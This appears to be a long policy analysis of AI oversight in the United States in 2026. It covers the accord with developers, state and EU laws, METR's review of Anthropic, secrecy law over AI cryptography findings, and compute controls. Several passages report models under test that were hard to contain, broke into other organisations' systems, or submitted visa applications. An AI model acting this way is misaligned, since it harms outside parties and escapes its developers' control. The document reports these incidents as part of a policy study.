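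Foreign investment review may be a closer model. Foreign buyers of American companies can usually choose whether to notify a federal committee of a purchase, but the president can later force them to sell a business that threatens national security. Many notify the committee anyway because clearance generally protects the deal from being reopened. The June scheme is backed by a similar threat but offers no comparable protection. A developer could give the NSA its full 30 days, accept every name on the government's list, and still receive an export letter the week after release.

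### Models used only inside a company

The June scheme ties government access to a model's release. A developer may ask about a model still in training, but the access period is counted back from the day other partners receive the model, and officials have encouraged companies to wait until a model is almost finished. If a company never releases a model, no access period is set, and the company could use the model for months to write software and do research without anyone in government having tested it.

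Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. She also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Although the sources are anonymous and their views are not a measurement of danger, these people work with the models.

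An AI model can affect people outside the company that built it even before release, and Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during safety testing, Nolan reported. One of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The final version of the White House framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly, according to Axios. Spies could also steal the weights of an unreleased model, and they would have more reason to do so if the model were more capable.

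Stricter review before release could widen the gap between the models developers use internally and the ones they sell. If every release means weeks of waiting and a customer list that officials must approve, a company has more reason to keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one. Developers also have a commercial reason to sell their best models, because their computing bills are enormous. But a model that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more in-house than on the market, at least for a while.

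Biden's revoked reporting duty would have covered some of these models, because it applied whenever a company trained a large enough model, even one it did not plan to sell. The June order could do something similar if the 30 days began when employees first used a covered frontier model for ordinary work. The main difficulty is practical, because developers produce more intermediate versions of a model than the government could test. The government would also have to test on the company's premises or move unfinished weights to its own computers, which would create another place from which they could be stolen. Advance notice would take fewer resources than testing. Officials would at least know that a powerful model existed and who was using it, and could ask to examine the few that worried them.

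## Voluntary accords and binding oversight law

Officials could get advance notice of a powerful internal model because its developer had promised it, because the developer had agreed it with the government, or because a law required it. The same goes for audits and incident reports. These arrangements differ in who writes the rule and who can punish a company for breaking it:

- Company pledge: the company writes the rule and may rewrite it. Customers, investors and staff can complain, but officials normally cannot punish a change of mind.
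- Agreement with government: companies and officials settle the text together. Unless it is a contract, officials have only publicity and leverage to use against a company that breaks it.
- Statutory duty: a legislature writes the rule, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.

Voluntary pledges are easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It did not need approval from anyone outside the company. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that a pause by one company would not help much if its competitors carried on.

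### The text of the September accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day he told agencies to use "super intelligence" as their name for AI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the company signatories: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four commitments. Each company is to:

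- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator make its own assessment of the controls;
- have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and oversee the repairs.

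The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with weak controls would therefore pass if they worked as designed.

Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, and that Huang and administration officials helped to shape it. The accord is formally an agreement with government, but one of the companies it is supposed to restrain wrote the first version. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Both companies train their own models and host those of other developers.

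Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The phrase has no legal meaning, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The promises could still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so over broken promises about privacy and security. Investors can sue over misleading statements. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise as vague as "robust internal controls".

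### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the government's task force for overseeing the accord. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), they include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, so at least one leader could try to enforce a broken promise. Clayton is the chair, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War, is a vice chair.

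The task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The accord sets no deadline for notification, so it is unclear what would count as a delay.

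According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and ways to bypass their models' safeguards. Anthropic would then report its mistakes to Michael, whose memorandum justified its exclusion from defence work. A company that expects its reports to be used against it will probably report less. Aviation regulators avoided a similar problem in the 1970s by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, run the confidential system they use to report errors.

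On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

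The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met representatives of the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is softer. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

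Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that had not yet examined any models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there are no clear penalties and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls should cover. The published commitments also do not specify which records an auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

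### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration had tried a similar approach. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on what their major models could and could not do.

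In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was a little over half of the available points, although OpenAI reached 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These figures understate what some companies did, because a company that guarded its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero, though the public could not tell it from one that had done nothing.

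Companies could also choose when a promise applied. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It called the release experimental and did not publish a safety report on the model until several weeks later. The September accord is weaker on this point because its signatories did not promise to publish anything. But it improves on the 2023 text by making a named committee of directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

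### The duties in force in Europe, California and New York

Three laws impose duties directly on developers of frontier models, and all three use training compute as a rough measure of danger.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | Extra duties above 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with the main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
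| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the European Union must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in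 November 2025, mainly delays duties for high-risk uses of AI and leaves the fines for general-purpose models unchanged.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, although they later stayed out of the American accord. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the Act, and the AI Office can use its powers against a company whether or not it signed.

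SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer writes its own framework, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer violates it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also covers models that a developer uses only internally, because large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from such use. The law does not require an outside audit.

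New York legislators originally passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought much of the Act into line with California's law and set up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals about 35 minutes of the rent that Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing capacity. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably worry a developer more. The European fines are large enough to matter on their own.

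### The federal effort to override state law

Federal law can override state law, a principle known as pre-emption, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Trump's allies first sought pre-emption through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill also failed.

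Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. Commerce also had to write rules that could deny some broadband money to states with such laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules, but it could not start until 90 days after Commerce had identified the laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the administration had missed deadlines under the order, and a late list from Commerce would delay the commission too.

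The September accord does little to help the federal case for preemption, because a voluntary promise is not federal law and cannot preempt a state duty. SB 53 remains binding, and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January, unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. Courts may also doubt that Congress gave a telecommunications regulator authority over AI models.

### METR's review of Anthropic

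METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links this "employee-like access" to the company's promises under the accord. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

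METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, new dangers could arrive faster than safeguards or regulators can adapt. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The result depends partly on which developers' models are included. METR's main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times the old rate for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times for models from all developers.

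The review also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold, which an outsider with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

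SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A regulator would have struggled to use that rule here, because the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and METR agreed that the risk was low. The public did not see the company's uncertainty, which METR found by reading the private report.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster research method could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell which concern mattered more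 for a particular deletion. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

A statute would not necessarily have produced a fuller public report. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The AI Act lets officials demand the underlying documents. METR worked at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and the company could decline to invite it again.

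Other evaluators may have closer ties to the companies they review. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators, Accenture, has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. The accord requires an "independent" auditor but does not define independence, so each company can decide how much such a tie matters.

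### Choosing between voluntary terms and statute

Voluntary terms can take effect quickly. The September accord went from a dinner conversation to a signing in about a week, whereas the Commission gained the power to fine model providers more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. Companies also know their systems better than any regulator, and may share more with evaluators they trust. METR probably learned more in eleven weeks than an agency with a few new inspectors could have. Companies can also update a voluntary standard when the technology changes, while a compute threshold in a statute can become outdated as training gets more efficient. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

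Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Voluntary terms work best when they cover things a company already wants to do, and the signatories had already taken or promised several of the accord's steps. Competition makes the costly steps harder, because a company that delays a model for an audit loses customers to one that does not. Even a careful company therefore has reason to want a duty that also binds its rivals.

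Enforcement of a voluntary agreement also depends on the attitude of whoever is in office. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A signatory without such ties could reasonably worry about unequal treatment, although the donation does not prove favouritism. Statutes give courts a rule to apply and leave a public record of how officials applied it, though they do not remove political influence.

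Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has argued for a federal statute on these grounds. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes her complaint that no federal agency has clear authority to act "when something goes wrong". She wants the largest companies to publish safety frameworks, comply with them and submit to outside audits. Federal and state regulators would be able to enforce and update the requirements. Her proposal would keep much of the accord's content. It would also keep the states involved, which the administration opposes.

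### Developers' proposals for a power to block releases

Some developers have asked for regulators to have stronger powers over AI than any American legislature has granted. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. That month Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment. Microsoft also proposed licensing for highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

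The companies have been less keen on specific bills. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before release. This was a large shift from his support for licensing two years earlier, although a developer can sincerely favour licensing in principle and reject a badly designed scheme.

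OpenAI addressed federal regulation again in 2026 with a blueprint that includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate". The gate would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government, which is weaker than a power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised the blueprint for presenting its items as a list when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

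The same criticism applies to any power to block a release. An agency first needs tests that measure the danger, people able to run them and a standard for deciding when a result is too dangerous. Without these, officials would either approve everything or refuse models on instinct. The developer would also need a deadline for the decision and the right of appeal that the June scheme lacks. The AI Office's power to order a model's withdrawal is narrower, because the office can normally act only after the model is on the market.

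## Secrecy orders and controls on knowledge

Even if an agency blocks a model's release, the developer could still publish what it has learned, such as its training method or a mathematical result that the model found. American officials normally cannot classify a private company's own discovery, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Congress has made exceptions for nuclear weapons and patent applications. Officials have also used export law to restrict what people may send abroad or share with foreigners.

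### Nuclear information

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power became "restricted data" as soon as it existed, and stayed secret until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In the government's view, the rule applies even to a private physicist who has never had a government contract. The Act also gave the government ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954 but kept the secrecy rule. Anyone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe it will harm the United States commits a crime, and the attorney general can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

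In 1979, the government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published material and interviews. Judge Robert Warren forbade publication in March. He feared that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day. No appeals court ruled on the case, so it remains unclear whether the Constitution allows the born-secret rule to silence someone who used public sources.

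The Act already applies to AI in one narrow way. If a model worked out a new weapon design, the government would probably regard the design as restricted data even before anyone had read it. It is much less clear whether the model's weights would also be restricted, because a model that can derive a design does not contain it in the way a document does.

Congress would have to define new categories to extend the rule to other AI knowledge. Weights would be the easiest to define, since they are identifiable files that a developer already guards. Training methods would be harder, because many of the ideas began in published papers and many researchers know them, including foreign citizens and people who will change employers. A born-secret rule for discoveries would have to describe results that nobody has found yet. If Congress covered "serious weaknesses in widely used encryption", for example,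 a student who found one and warned the software's maker might be committing a crime.

### Patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation. The number of orders in force passed 6,000 in 2022, and most were renewals.

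In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. His university protested, and officials withdrew the order within about two months. The NSA then sought voluntary cooperation, and from 1981 some cryptographers sent it their papers before publication. It could ask for changes but not require them.

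The Act would rarely affect an AI developer, because a company that never applies for a patent cannot receive an order, and most developers protect their weights and best training methods as trade secrets. Mathematical discoveries normally cannot be patented. However, the Act gives inventors more protection than the voluntary scheme for testing models before release, because it provides for yearly review, an appeal and compensation.

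### Encryption software

Until the 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as munitions, on the same list as missiles and tanks. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence because posting code on the internet would let foreigners download it, and he sued in 1995.

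In Bernstein's challenge to the export controls on encryption, a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export list that year but kept the licence requirement. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, a firm deadline or proper review by a court. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government changed the rules so that people could post publicly available source code after notifying officials. The courts never settled the constitutional question.

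The controls also did harm at home. American companies had sold foreigners deliberately weakened "export-grade" encryption. In 2015, fifteen years after the policy ended, researchers found that many websites, including American ones, still supported it, which left their visitors less secure.

Bernstein's argument would protect training methods and discoveries better than weights, because a paper on how to train a model, or a proof that an encryption system has a flaw, explains something to its readers, while people don't read billions of learned numbers for ideas. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. Officials could meet the Ninth Circuit panel's objections by providing clear standards, a deadline and access to a judge,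 without conceding that weights are speech.

### Export controls on model weights

The Biden administration applied export law to AI model weights in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Many companies based in the United States and allied countries would have been exempt. The rule did not cover open weights, since export law generally does not restrict published information.

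The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The control on weights formally stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, although accounts often call the announcement a withdrawal. The control therefore still existed, unenforced, when the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Neither of the legal grounds that Mayer Brown found in the department's letter relied on it.

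The June letter was the nearest thing to a successor to the 2025 rule, and it restricted more. The 2025 rule would have stopped Anthropic from sending its weights to many foreign companies, but those companies could still have used Claude on American servers. The letter stopped foreigners from using the two models at all. It also covered "deemed exports", which occur when someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. This part of export law comes closest to controlling knowledge, because the government can use it to decide which of a company's researchers may work on a model. Commerce lifted this restriction along with the rest on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

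No standing rule now names model weights. When BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, announced the November rule, it described only remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The department could still send another company a private letter. But a letter cannot recall published weights, so export controls on open models have to work at some other point, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Export controls also do little to prevent theft, because someone stealing weights would not apply for a licence.

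### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Officials have not announced using any of these laws in response to the weaknesses that AI models found in encryption in 2026, and appear to have relied on cooperation. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the developers had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics.

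The NSA then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither the agency nor the companies have publicly confirmed the request. VandeHei also heard of it but could not establish whether every company complied.

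The public first heard about a different discovery, theoretical research on the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic published the research on 30 November, having already shown it to outside cryptographers and the government. Two days after publication, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It was not clear at first whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published research.

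In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies confirmed that they had separately found other weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the names of the affected systems, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not mention a pause and defended continued testing as a way to give defenders time to act.

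The government would have found it hard to compel this silence. The findings were not nuclear secrets, and an invention secrecy order requires a patent application. Export rules cover some technology for defeating encryption, so the Commerce Department might have required a licence to share unpublished details with foreign colleagues, but it would have had more trouble stopping the companies from publishing them. But both companies had their own reasons to keep the details secret, and neither would have wanted to be responsible for an attack on a bank.

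The fear of losing access to information can also keep experts silent without any statute. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that those who speak publicly risk being cut off from further information. A cryptographer who was cut off would miss perhaps the most important event of their career.

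VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If true, this broader claim matters more than the pause, but it is hard to assess because he does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them. It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that companies need no permission to release a model.

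### Secrecy and open science

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly when people need time to fix them. She distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself, arguing that people trust encryption because it has survived attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument does not depend on her own interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, or on that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her in their statement and want to keep doing the research.

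Whether a pause makes sense depends mainly on how a hostile state would get the result. A pause leaves less to steal, but if the state's own researchers would find the result anyway, a pause in America only delays the warning to defenders. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear such theft by China. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too, although both had models that few competitors could match. Limiting the work to a small, well-guarded team would reduce the risk of theft without giving up the warning, so that part of the NSA's reported request is easier to defend than the pause.

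Keeping the method secret harms defenders less than it would with most software flaws. A programmer usually has to understand a bug to fix it, but an organisation can switch to the new encryption standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Hiding which systems are affected does more harm, because organisations cannot tell what to replace first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how speculation grew more dire without this information. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would be more expensive than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Naming the affected systems would show attackers where to look, but outside experts were already guessing which systems they were from the methods that the NSA told operators to remove.

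The secrecy has left some companies better informed than others. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, received a briefing, according to a post by its chief executive that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Smaller companies had to rely on public statements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a short notice on 3 December that named no affected algorithms. Secrecy also cannot protect encrypted messages that foreign spies have already copied and plan to read later. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting such data.

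The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Weaknesses that others have not fixed can help it do the latter. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose the security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. There is no public evidence that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, but given its conflict of interest, it should not decide alone how long to delay disclosure.

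Some earlier secrets in cryptography lasted much longer than others. In the 1970s IBM researchers helped design a national encryption standard that could resist a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, and after talks with the NSA they kept the technique secret. Academics rediscovered and published it about sixteen years later. The standard's users were protected during that time, but other designers built ciphers that were vulnerable to the technique. British intelligence had a shorter lead in public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Its mathematicians developed the main ideas between 1970 and 1973, and American academics published their own versions in 1976 and 1977.

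AI will probably shorten these periods, because a developer can run many copies of a model on the same problem. Every other laboratory also learned from the announcements that there was something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Secrecy might protect the companies until they finish, but it is unlikely to last long enough for agencies that keep to the original timetable.

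## Control of chips, data centres and cloud computing

Governments have tried to control AI through compute because a chip can be in only one place at a time, unlike a mathematical result, which nobody can take back once it has spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument for this approach.

### Why compute is easier to govern than software

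Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments can use computing power to regulate AI. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access. Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of them using ASML's machines.

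Data and algorithms lack most of these properties. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the paper cites American officials' failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. A trained model is also easy to copy, and running one copy takes far less compute than training the model. The paper therefore expected compute controls to work better on the development of models than on their use. It also warned that smuggling and more efficient algorithms could weaken the controls, and both have happened since.

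### Who has the computing power

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's AI computing capacity in January at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts of power. An H100 equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind these figures, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

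Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Google designed the chips for about three quarters of its share. A control applied only at Nvidia would therefore miss Google's own chips, which provide nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute. A control at TSMC would cover both companies' chips, because TSMC makes them.

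The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute, so a regulator who wanted to cut off either company would have to send most of the orders to the chips' owners. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of it to choose which advertisements and posts to show people. A limit on all large computing sites would therefore affect many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models.

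The largest AI data centre is now New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

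Epoch AI found these sites with satellite images, building permits and company statements, and often estimated their power from the cooling equipment on the roof. Sastry and colleagues were evidently right that large sites are hard to hide. Smaller ones are harder to find, and Epoch AI says its coverage is weakest below 100 megawatts. This is a serious gap, because a site just under that size could hold about 70,000 H100s, enough to reach the California SB 53 threshold of 10^26 operations in about six weeks at typical efficiency.

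### Export licences for chips

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The chip controls in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, with licence requirements that Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes as global. Eighteen allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would each have been capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s until the end of 2027, although trusted data-centre companies could have obtained more.

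The Trump administration's decision not to enforce the rule left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, including for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

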